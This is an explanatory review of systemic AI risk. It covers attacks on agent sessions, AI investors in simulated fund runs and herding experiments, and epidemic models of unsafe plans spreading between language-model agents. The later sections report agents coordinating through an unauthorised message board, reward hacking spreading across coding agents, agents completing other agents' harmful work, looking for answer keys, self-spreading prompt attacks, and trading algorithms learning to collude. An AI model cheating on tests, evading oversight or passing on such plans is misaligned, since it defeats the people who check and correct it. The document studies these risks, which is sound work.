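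If each step has a chance *h* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The table applies this formula to a 12-step session, using probabilities from Nagaraj and Lee's simulation and a hypothetical reach of 10,000 euros.

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one harmful action | 4.7% | 91% |
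| Share of damage not repaired | 15% | 75% |
| Reach | €10,000 | €25,000 |
| Expected harm | about €70 | about €17,000 |

If 3 per cent of sessions come under attack, the expected harm is about 580 euros a session. Averaging each factor over all sessions and then multiplying the averages would give only about 130 euros, because an attack raises all three factors at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's fuller simulation, the expected harm was 2.1 times the estimate from multiplying averages, and 98 per cent of the most harmful 1 per cent of sessions were under attack.

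Nagaraj and Lee argue that the comparison with lending fails at the last step, because agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Money set aside can replace lost money, but it cannot recall leaked customer records. Cecchetti and colleagues expect that adjusting existing tools, above all capital and liquidity requirements, will probably be enough to keep the financial system resilient, though they acknowledge that reliance on a few similar models may require more. The two positions mostly concern different kinds of loss.

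Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible and the possible damage is large, no amount of review or repair is enough, so firms must make the action impossible, for example by withdrawing the agent's permission to take it. The proof assumes that review cannot stop the action before it takes effect. They accept that the result weakens if reviewers can sometimes stop it in time, as they could at a bank that held every large transfer for an hour.

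Their case for reverse stress tests is also strongest here, because a firm can start from the irreversible event without guessing how an attacker might cause it. In a version of the simulation where reviewers could block harmful actions, at least 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still ended in an irreversible loss. At that rate, a firm running a million sessions a year would suffer 660 such losses. If it could tolerate only one every ten years, review would have to become 6,600 times more effective. The rate is invented, but even if it were a hundred times too high, better review alone would hardly be enough.

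In the simulation, a moderate push on every weakness at once raised harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times each of the firm's limits. Making attacks on different sessions more correlated did not breach any limit, because each limit applied to a single session. A firm that tests its agents one session at a time could therefore miss the risk that they all fail together, much as supervisors can when they test banks separately.

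### Finding the most likely route to a given loss

Working backwards from a loss usually turns up many possible causes. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, chooses among them using large-deviations theory, the part of probability that studies how rare events come about. As the loss grows, nearly all the ways of reaching it become negligible compared with the most likely ones, and Deo calls a scenario plausible if it is close to these.

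Suppose a financial system fails when two independent shocks, each measured in standard deviations, add up to 6 or more. If the shocks are normally distributed, the chance that both exceed 3 is about 1 in 550,000, while the chance that the first alone exceeds 6 is about 1 in a billion. A supervisor should therefore prepare for two fairly bad shocks together.

Now suppose extreme shocks are more common, and the chance that a shock exceeds *x* is e<sup>−√*x*</sup>. The chance that both shocks exceed 3 is 3 per cent, but the chance that the first exceeds 6 is 9 per cent. A large loss is now more likely to come from one extreme shock than from two moderate ones, and increasingly so for larger losses. Which is more likely therefore depends on how quickly the probability of a shock falls as its size increases, which is hard to learn from a short record.

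Deo's method stretches recorded shocks, enlarging the biggest shock in each observation the most. With a stretching factor of 2, shocks of 3 and 1 become 6 and about 1.4. Under Deo's assumptions, the stretched observations that cause large losses cluster around the most likely routes to such losses, even if no loss of that size is on record. In tests on a simulated network of reinsurers and another of banks, the method reproduced the pattern of severe losses, including in cases where rival methods generated no severe losses.

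Those tests did not involve AI, and Deo knew the true probabilities because the networks were simulated. The method also assumes that the way shocks combine in a severe crisis can be inferred from milder ones. That may hold for falling share prices, but it is doubtful for a new AI model with no record, and more so for an attack, because an attacker can deliberately choose an unlikely combination. Nagaraj and Lee therefore rank attacks by what they would cost the attacker, not by how often they have occurred. That seems the better measure for deliberate harm, but nobody has yet estimated the costs.

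### Faster crises in places nobody is watching

Danielsson and Uthemann treat a financial crisis as each institution's choice between running and staying. Suppose an investor gains 2 by staying if the others stay, loses 10 by staying if they run, and loses 1 by leaving at once. Staying is better only if the chance of a run is below 25 per cent. AI can speed up a crisis without changing these payoffs, because it lets every investor re-estimate the chance of a run within seconds. Investors whose systems use the same data or vendor will tend to see their estimates pass 25 per cent at the same time.

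Cecchetti and colleagues add that people tend to abandon an algorithm quickly once they see it make mistakes, so discovering a flaw in a widely used model could itself start a rush to undo the positions based on it. But if every system predicts that the others will hold their positions, a scare could pass faster than it would among people.

Danielsson and Uthemann also worry about where crises begin. Authorities can monitor only part of the financial system, and trouble tends to build up in the rest. An AI system seeking profit, or helping someone evade the rules or attack the financial system, can examine far more possibilities than a human team and is more likely to find the weak points. In a later version of the paper, Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how effectively the authorities engage with AI.

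Danielsson and Uthemann's reasoning is sound, but they do not calibrate it, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed that runs can be very fast even without AI agents making the decisions. How much faster AI would make them is unknown.

Their proposal that the authorities use their own AI systems to run stress tests directly with firms' systems would help to find out. The Bank of England had to ask firms what they would do in a market shock, whereas an automated test could record what their software did and be repeated thousands of times with different shocks. The results would mean little unless firms connected the systems they use for trading, with the same permissions and limits.

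## Experiments with AI investors in simulated markets

Experiments can measure how AI investors behave, which mathematical models have to assume. Researchers put AI programs into a simulated market, control the information each one receives and what it can earn, and change one condition at a time. The results so far are mixed on whether AI makes markets more or less stable.

### A run on a mutual fund

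The most detailed experiment concerns a mutual fund, which pools investors' money to buy assets. If many investors want their money back at once, the fund has to sell assets at low prices, and the investors who stay bear the cost. Each investor therefore faces the choice Danielsson and Uthemann describe between running and staying.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the ECB, gave this choice to AI investors. Fifty investors own one share each. Twenty of them never redeem, and the other 30 either redeem now for a payment of 1 or stay until the fund's investments pay off. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

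2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, stands for the strength of the economy. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 all do. It beats redeeming as long as fewer than 20 others redeem.

The game has two thresholds. Below *θ* = 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody else redeems, so everyone should redeem. Above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77), staying pays more than 1 even if all 29 others redeem, so everyone should stay. Between the thresholds, in theory, either everyone stays or everyone redeems, because each choice is best if the others make it too. If everyone redeems, the result is a panic, in which investors give up money they would have earned if all had stayed.

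The range in which a panic is possible depends on how hard the assets are to sell. It would end at 0.54 if the fund had to sell 1.05 of assets to raise 1, and at 0.97 if it had to sell 1.35.

### Why trial-and-error learners leave a sound fund

Some of the AI investors used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of what staying and redeeming pay at each level of *θ*. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random in order to explore. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

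new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Anand and colleagues trained 30 AI investors together over 500,000 episodes, without giving them the rules of the game, and repeated the training 25 times. The chance that an investor would choose at random fell from nearly 100 per cent at the start of training to below 1 per cent by the end.

When the fund always paid the amount given by the formula, the learners all redeemed if *θ* was below 0.56 and all stayed invested if it was above. This is the best switching point for an investor who expects each of the others to redeem or stay with equal probability, which is roughly what they do early in training. The learners therefore avoided a panic in most of the range of *θ* where one was possible.

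Anand and colleagues then changed the fund's investments so that, instead of returning 2*θ* for certain, they returned 2 with probability *θ* and otherwise defaulted, returning nothing. The average return is the same, so an investor who cares only about the average should act as before. The learners instead redeemed at values of *θ* up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying in the fund is better whatever the others do.

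Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and a learner correctly estimates that staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is so long that it is very likely to happen at some point. The learner then redeems, so it gets no evidence that its estimate is too low. Random choices could correct the mistake, but by then they are rare. A default also affects everyone who stayed, so the learners tend to switch to redeeming together, and each one that switches makes staying less rewarding for the rest.

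Further runs support this explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2, to below the upper threshold. At *θ* = 0.8, the learners first found that staying was best, but most then drifted back to redeeming. Those that learned faster, by giving more weight to recent payoffs, drifted back sooner, and the slowest had not done so when the training ended. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends partly on when Anand and colleagues stopped the training.

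The learners also had less information than most real investors, because they could learn how staying in the fund would turn out only by staying in it. An investor who has sold out of a fund can still look up its later returns, and a program with that information would keep correcting its estimate. Anand and colleagues accept that constant experimenting would reduce the bias, but consider it unrealistic because experiments cost money. That argument is good for things a trader can learn only by trading, such as how far a large order moves the price, but weaker for a fund's published returns.

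### Why identical language models disagree

The other AI investors were 30 separate copies of R1-0528, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2025. Each copy received a written description of the game, including the formula, and reasoned its way to a single decision, with no earlier rounds to learn from. Anand and colleagues set the model's randomness to the minimum and ran the experiment three times.

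All the models redeemed when *θ* was below the lower threshold and stayed when it was above the upper one. The possibility of default barely affected their choices, because they worked out the average payoff and compared it with 1. Between the thresholds, some copies of the same model redeemed and others stayed, despite having the same instructions.

R1 writes out its reasoning, so Anand and colleagues had another language model sort these texts by what each investor expected the others to do. At *θ* = 0.55, the investors who expected everyone to settle on the best joint outcome stayed. Those who expected the rest to play safe, thought both choices equally likely, or wanted to guard against the worst case redeemed. Written reasoning does not always reveal what produced a model's answer, but arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain the split. At 0.55, staying is worthwhile only if fewer than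 13.3 others redeem, and the average figure in the reasoning texts was 13.6. The game gives no reason to prefer one expectation about the others, and tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to change which one it adopted.

Anand and colleagues stress that such a split makes the outcome hard to predict. The split can still do less damage than a full run. If 15 investors redeem at *θ* = 0.6, those who stay receive 1.07, which is more than those who left receive.

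In another version of the game, nobody knew *θ* exactly, and each investor got a private reading that was slightly off. In theory this removes the ambiguity, because each investor can use its own reading to estimate what the others have seen, and only one cutoff is consistent with everyone reasoning this way. With these numbers, investors should redeem if their reading is below about 0.57. The language models came close to this solution. In the round that Anand and colleagues analysed in detail, *θ* was 0.55 and readings were up to 0.05 off. All 30 models expected the others to follow a cutoff, and 16 redeemed while 14 stayed, depending on their readings.

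| | Q-learning investors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* known, no default | All switch at 0.56 | Split between 0.50 and 0.77 |
| *θ* known, fund can default | Redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Private readings within 0.01, no default | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| Private readings within 0.05, no default | Redeem more than theory predicts | Close to theory |

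The less accurate readings pushed the Q-learners towards redeeming because those with low readings left and reduced the payoff for everyone else. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the work, describes the learners as unresponsive to private readings. That fits the case in which the fund can default and the readings are accurate, where the learners redeem at almost every level of *θ*, but not the results without default.

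### A herding experiment first run on professionals

A Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), is more reassuring about language models. Hansen and Lee used the models to repeat an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had first run on financial professionals. The experiment studies herding, defined here as ignoring one's own information to follow other people's trades.

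In the experiment, an asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0. Traders act one after another. Each gets a private hint about the value and can see the earlier trades, and the price adjusts after every trade. Suppose each hint is right 70 per cent of the time, and the first trader gets a good hint and buys. The price rises from 50 to 70, which is the asset's average value given one good hint. If the second trader gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so the second trader should sell at 70. Buying because the first trader bought would be herding, and the second trader would overpay.

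The language models relied on their private hints more than the professionals had. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. But following the crowd is sometimes profitable. If the price has risen only to 60 after two good hints, a third trader with a bad hint should still buy, because the three hints together make the asset worth 70 on average. When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models herded when it was profitable. Their greater reliance on private hints therefore depends partly on the wording of the instructions. The models also showed some human biases.

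In the Atlanta Fed's panel discussion *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described tests of language models' judgement. The tests used seven thinly disguised episodes of market stress, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models tended to stay calm in serious crises and overreact to minor trouble. Kedrosky blames their training data, because the people who wrote it were worst at predicting turning points and extremes.

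An investor who stays calm does not add to a panic, but may also fail to reduce risk in time. The models may also have identified the episodes from their training data. For the 2008 crash, that data would include the later market recovery, which could make their responses calmer. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would assess a crisis that is not in their training data.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

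AI investors can also act together in ways other than a run. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates trading programs that learn by trial and error and have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on this information, the price moves close to the true value and most of their profit disappears. Each of them earns more if they all hold back, because the price then moves less. The programs learned to hold back without communicating or being told to collude.

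Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happens. In one, the programs learn to punish heavy trading. If the price moves more than it should have, they treat this as a sign that a rival has traded heavily, and trade heavily themselves for a while, which makes it unprofitable for any program to trade more heavily than the others. In the other, which involves no strategy, a program stops trading heavily after losing money on it by chance, even though heavy trading would have been profitable on average.

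This second mechanism resembles the hot stove effect, as Anand and colleagues point out, but the consequences for the programs are opposite. Traders that avoid heavy trading earn higher profits at the expense of everyone who trades with them, while investors that avoid staying in a fund earn lower profits. Anand and colleagues call the first outcome "win-win" for the algorithms and the second "lose-lose".

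Thierry Foucault of the business school HEC Paris described a related experiment on the panel at the Atlanta Fed. He and his colleagues let algorithms set the price of an asset, and the algorithms typically stopped learning before they reached the competitive price. The researchers could easily describe the algorithms' behavior but found it very hard to explain or predict. Foucault sees this as a problem for regulators, who need to know how traders will respond to new market rules before adopting them.

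Collusion of this kind makes trading more expensive and prices less informative, which is harmful but not a systemic failure. It could contribute to a systemic failure if a few algorithms came to dominate a market and then stopped trading under stress, leaving nobody else ready to buy. The experiments do not test whether this would happen.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the learning method. In the redemption game, both kinds of investor faced the same payoffs, but the Q-learners reacted to defaults they had experienced, while the language models reacted to a description that gave the exact probability of default. The language models' calm behavior depended on that description. In a real market, they would have to estimate the probability and could get it wrong.

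An AI investor's behavior also depends on the experiment's payoffs. Investors that learn to avoid actions that led to losses will trade less if heavy trading caused the losses, and will withdraw their money if staying invested did. The same program could therefore appear to stabilize the market in one experiment and endanger it in another.

Differences in information explain much of the rest. Hansen and Lee's models received hints that were often wrong, so models that followed their own hints traded in different directions. In the redemption game, the readings could be nearly identical. Suppose bad news lowers *θ* from 0.59 to 0.55. If the readings are accurate to within 0.05, the theory that the language models closely followed predicts that redemptions rise from 32 per cent of active investors to 72 per cent. If they are accurate to within 0.01, redemptions jump from zero to 100 per cent.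 Every investor uses the same rule in both cases, and only the variation in their data differs. More accurate data can therefore make a run more sudden. This is another reason, besides the risk of shared errors, to worry about common data suppliers as well as common models.

These experiments are good at showing how a particular program acts under set conditions. Researchers can rerun a market with a single change, such as a small payment after default, and attribute the difference in behaviour to it, which records of actual trading rarely allow. But the experiments cannot show how often those conditions occur in real markets. In the redemption game, each simulated market contained only one kind of AI and no people. Anand and colleagues leave mixed markets to future research, along with language models that learn from repeated play and might combine the habits of both types of investor.

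Markets in which only some investors are AI systems may behave very differently. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel about a simulation in which AI systems that adapt to one another made the market move in step and go through a series of crises when they held only about 6 per cent of it, or even less. Meng and Chen's formula, with their other estimates unchanged, implies that the same share would make extreme losses at most about 3 per cent larger. The results probably differ because Kedrosky assumed that each AI system watches the entire market in real time, so even a few can react to everything. Supervisors cannot use either result to determine what share is dangerous in practice until somebody measures how closely real trading systems respond to each other.

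### Project Logos and the Bank of England's view

Central banks have begun to build a more realistic experiment. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), announced in June, is a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will simulate a financial market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. The central banks want to see how the language models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

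This should fill some of the gaps in the redemption game, where each language model chose once between two actions. The June announcement contained a design but no results. The comparison with rule-based managers is also limited, because language models that herd more than fixed rules do might still herd less than human managers, who can panic too. Hansen and Lee could compare language models with people because professionals had already taken part in the same experiment.

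Two months earlier, in April, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was working with other countries to study how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). She was responding to the committee's criticism that the Bank had taken a "wait-and-see" approach.

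Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system. In May 2024 he warned that neural networks could learn to profit from making a shock worse, and that research had shown a risk of collusion (Reuters, 2024). In October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The two statements are compatible because the first was about what trading agents could learn to do and the second was about the market at the time.

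Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a talk to a quantitative finance workshop (Bank of England, *Speeches*). According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning the readiness of traders to buy when others need to sell. The Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns about volatility and liquidity that month (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

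Of these warnings, the one about collusion has the firmest support, because researchers have found collusion in several simulated markets. The evidence on volatility is more mixed. Breeden warned in June that agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all responding in the same way to the same signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). In the experiments, Q-learners did respond in the same way, but identical language models did so only when the right choice was clear or when they had accurate private readings.

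Since the danger depends on the type of AI, Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators find out which types investors use and how firms train them. They also favour safeguards that don't require this information, such as automatic trading halts. Meng and Chen's simulation gives some reason for caution about halts, because slowing down trading made their market more volatile. But a halt differs from a permanent speed limit, and researchers could test a halt with little effort by adding it to the redemption game.

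## Epidemic models of unsafe behaviour spreading between AI agents

The AI investors in simulated markets affected each other only through trades, prices and payoffs. AI agents that work together can also read each other's messages and files, so one agent's bad idea can reach the others directly. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), by Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent, adapts the epidemic model to this kind of spread. Its starting point is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

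### An infection in the context

The model puts each agent session (a single run of an agent) in one of four states. A *susceptible* session has a clean context. The context is the text the agent is working from, such as its instructions, messages, files and own earlier steps. An *exposed* session has received part of an unsafe plan but has not acted on it or passed it on. An *infected* session acts on the plan or passes it on. A *recovered* session has stopped doing so because the agent corrected itself or somebody reset or isolated it.

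Infection changes only the context, not the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Two sessions of one model can therefore be in different states at once, and a session that has been reset can be reinfected with the same plan. A developer who tests the model only with clean contexts will not see how it behaves when infected.

Some unsafe behaviour is stored in a model's weights, so clearing the agent's context would not remove it. For example, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained coding models until they cheated on their tests, then used two of them as sources to see whether the cheating would spread to other agents.

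Wu and colleagues distinguish between starting an unsafe plan and adopting one. They call the first unprompted deviation an "accidental mutation". For example, an agent working on a hard problem might look for the answer key. A second agent that would rarely think of this itself may still do it if the first agent has described it in its notes as work in progress.

### From one deviation to an outbreak

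Small chances of deviation add up over many decisions, as they did over an agent's steps in Nagaraj and Lee's model. If each decision has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of an unsafe deviation, the chance of at least one deviation across 200,000 decisions is about 86 per cent. A developer who checked 1,000 decisions beforehand would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding no deviations.

How far the plan spreads depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the number of other agents an infected agent reaches before it recovers, multiplied by the share of them that adopt the plan. Suppose an infected agent shares its plan every five minutes on average and recovers after ten minutes, so that it reaches two others. If 40 per cent adopt the plan, R is 0.8. The average outbreak is then 1/(1 − 0.8), or five agents including the first, by the same calculation as in Meng and Chen's multiplier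 for market losses.

| Share that adopt | R | Average outbreak from one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.7 agents |
| 40% | 0.8 | 5 agents |
| 49% | 0.98 | 50 agents |
| 60% | 1.2 | No limit in an unlimited population |

If each infected agent reaches exactly two others, and each of those independently has a 60 per cent chance of adopting the unsafe behaviour, 44 per cent of outbreaks still die out by chance.

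In the example, 200,000 decisions produce two deviations on average, which lead to ten infected agents at 40 per cent adoption. Halving the rate of deviations would reduce the number of infected agents to five, but halving adoption would reduce it to about three. The difference is greater above the threshold, because rarer deviations mean fewer outbreaks but do not make each outbreak smaller. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that developers should train agents to resist and correct other agents' unsafe plans, as well as to avoid starting their own.

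An average adoption rate can also mislead when agents run on different models. Suppose half the agents adopt an unsafe plan 10 per cent of the time and the other half 80 per cent. If each infected agent reaches two others, one of each kind, R is 0.9 and outbreaks die out. If both contacts are of the agent's own kind, R is 1.6 among the more susceptible half. Wu and colleagues allow for this with a table of who infects whom, and R is that table's largest eigenvalue.

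### What agents do after exposure

Wu and colleagues tested the difference between starting a harmful action and adopting one from another agent. They built 20 simulated work scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software, each of which could end in a harmful action or a safe one. The tested agent received an ordinary task, a direct request for the harmful action, or an unfinished record of another agent's work towards that action with an instruction to continue it. The researchers used a protected log to count only harmful actions that the tested agent itself carried out. The main results cover four model routes, where a route is a model as supplied by a particular provider.

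| Model route | Harm in ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after exposure to unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, modified | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The gap between the first and last columns is large enough to support the main idea. The exact figures are less reliable because Wu and colleagues ran each scenario only once per condition, so 5 per cent is one case in 20. Zero cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14 per cent, so the experiment does not show that deviations are rare. The 95 per cent figure comes from a model modified to weaken its refusals, which also wrote the unsafe records. The other models range from 40 to 85 per cent after exposure.

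DeepSeek's model did harm after exposure but not after a direct request in nine scenarios. There were no scenarios where it did harm only after a direct request. An agent that usually refuses harmful requests may still finish another agent's harmful work.

A model can avoid harm without recovering, however. When Wu and colleagues cut the unsafe records short, DeepSeek's model did no harm in 60 trials, but it never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 trials and left the other 38 unresolved.

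This experiment covers one handover from one agent to another, but an epidemic needs many. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides some evidence of wider spread. A single cheat that the system had accepted spread through teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when working alone. Cheating also passed from neighbour to neighbour in networks of 256 agents. The agents could see in a shared record what a teammate had done and that the system had accepted it.

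### Assumed and measured values of R

Wu and colleagues did not measure how many others an infected agent reaches or how fast it recovers, and they stress that R cannot be estimated from their results. Treating the harm rates above as adoption rates gives only a rough approximation, because an agent can pass on a plan without acting on it. On that assumption, R would exceed 1 if an infected agent reached more than 2.5 others at a rate of 40 per cent, or more than 1.2 at 85 per cent. An agent that reports to a single supervisor would be below both thresholds, while one that posts to a board with dozens of readers would be far above them.

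Operators may not know how many other agents their own agents can reach. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found that two supposedly separate runs could exchange information under one tool's default settings.

Researchers can get almost any R by assuming the missing numbers. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of a self-spreading attack, estimates R at 21 to 32. Its success rates come from experiments, but it assumes that an infected agent contacts five others per cycle and that operators clear 5 per cent of infections per cycle. If operators cleared 50 per cent per cycle, the same calculation would give roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

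*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to a measurement by simulating groups of 30 people whose AI assistants read and wrote shared documents, then using the logs to trace which agents infected which. Across four models, agents infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and this average (R) fell below 1 as clean agents ran out. Of the infected agents, 53 per cent infected no others, while the most infectious 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. Transmission was slightly less concentrated than Ferguson and colleagues assumed for COVID-19.

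These values describe the simulation and should not be applied to real offices. The researchers arranged the exchange of documents so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach every agent, which makes an early R above 1 less surprising. A service outside the group also helped the attack. Each model's figure is based on only 19 to 30 early infections, and the highest, 2.1, is due in large part to one agent that infected 19 others.

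Epidemic models can also be tested against the course of a real outbreak. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits one to logs of real attacks on groups of cooperating agents, with a mean squared error of 0.029 in the share of agents infected. The typical error is therefore about 17 percentage points, small enough to tell a large outbreak from a small one. But fitting a model to a past outbreak is easier than predicting a new one.

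### Better answers and more contagion

The simplest way to lower R is to let agents talk to fewer others, but their communication serves a purpose. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) work out when a network can be both accurate and safe from the spread of errors.

To model accuracy, they assume each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and those of the agents connected to it. If each answer has a 65 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, an agent needs 16 connections for its vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. To model contagion, they assume an agent holding a false claim passes it along each connection 0.12 times on average before somebody corrects it. R is 0.12 multiplied by the number of connections and by the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. The table applies this to a network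 of 32 agents.

| Chance of adopting a false claim | R with 16 connections | Connections that keep R below 1 | Connections that meet both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.32 | Any number | 16 to 31 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.64 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.28 | Up to 12 | None |

In the last row, no network that gives every agent the same number of connections is both accurate enough and safe. The designer has to either accept less accurate answers or make the agents harder to fool.

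The trade-off depends on how much the number of messages an agent sends grows with its number of connections. If each agent has a fixed number of messages to divide among its contacts, adding a connection leaves fewer messages for each of the others, and R stays the same however dense the network is. Limiting total messages might therefore achieve much of what cutting connections would, although in simulations the chance of a large outbreak still varied somewhat with the number of connections.

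Niu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and the assumption of independent answers is optimistic. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra opinions would add less accuracy than the table shows, while each connection would still spread errors. The range that meets both goals would then be narrower or empty.

Niu and colleagues' experiment with six copies of the language model Grok 4.3 adds less than it seems to. They gave one agent a false report and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, always a third of those exposed. But each agent had been told how reliable its own private source and the report were, and the model followed the more reliable one in every decision. The proportion was a third because two of the six private sources were less reliable than the report.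 Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this tests whether the model follows instructions, not how easily it picks up errors by itself.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) also reports that, among three agents that judged other agents' work, preferences faded along a chain but reinforced each other when each agent was connected to the other two. This evidence is weak, with only two runs per measurement and no statistically significant difference from a random baseline.

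### Where the analogy fails

People who recover from an infection are often immune for a while, but a reset agent is as susceptible as before. With an R of 1.2 and lasting immunity, the standard equations have about 31 per cent of the population catching the infection before it disappears. Without immunity, the infection persists, with about 17 per cent of the population infected at any time. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, found something like this persistence in crowds of simulated people run by language models, where the alarmed share settled above zero. Documents can also sustain an outbreak. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulation, one document kept infecting new readers for 41 of the run's roughly 50 time steps, so resetting its author would not have ended the outbreak.

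*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on, and found that a short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. Warned agents often talked infected ones out of the idea. Operators could give every agent this warning at once, at almost no cost. The paper also found no highly successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, despite several attempts. But a warning may work less well against a convenient shortcut that looks like normal work. In the study of coding models that learned to cheat, explicit prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating during training but did not prevent it.

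Ideas also change as agents retell them. In some of the chains run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents kept passing a message on at the same rate after it had lost most of the original idea. R would look steady in such a chain even though the harm had faded.

The main difference between AI agents and the people in an epidemic model is that agents evaluate what they are told. The epidemic equations treat every exposure as a separate chance of infection, so if one exposure infects 10 per cent of agents, ten exposures infect 65 per cent. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how often a language model accepted a claim about tomorrow's weather as more of its ten peers endorsed it. Acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, changing little with the first few endorsements and then rising sharply. A plausible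 claim needed about three endorsements from experts to reach a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, but more than nine from unreliable sources.

The standard model can mislead when the curve is S-shaped. A test with a single exposure could find no adoption and miss a claim that would spread once several agents had repeated it. Clustered contacts, which slow a disease, helped the claim spread. In borderline cases, it reached 67 per cent of agents in clustered networks and 43 per cent in more random ones. Once every agent believed the claim, the belief persisted after the agents that had kept pushing it were removed. However, Banerjee and Moghaddas used two small models, and the agents that Wu and colleagues tested often needed only one exposure, perhaps because they inherited a whole record of work rather than a bare claim. It is still unclear which pattern is more common among current agents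 in ordinary use.

Finally, designers decide an agent's contacts. An operator can cut a message channel in seconds or route it through a checker, which is much easier than closing schools for a few months to slow a disease. Operators can also keep a full log of what each agent read, while epidemiologists have no such record for a human population. Wu and colleagues propose experiments that use these logs to trace an unsafe plan from session to session and to distinguish agents that copied it from agents that found the same shortcut independently.

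## Simulated societies of language models, and how far they can be trusted

Researchers need a population of agents to observe if they want to trace an unsafe plan from one agent to another. When they cannot observe a real population, they can simulate one using language models, which can now play both the agents and the people around them, such as staff who disconnect the agents or customers who panic.

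### From rules to characters

To build a classical agent-based model, a researcher gives each actor a starting state and a rule for acting, decides who can see whom, and has a computer apply the rules round after round. Suppose 100 depositors hear that their bank's AI system has failed. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must withdraw before that depositor does. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first depositor withdraws unprompted, the second follows, and the run continues until everyone has withdrawn. If the depositor with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the run would stop after a single withdrawal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such models in 1978. Their outcomes can depend on small differences between people that an average would hide.

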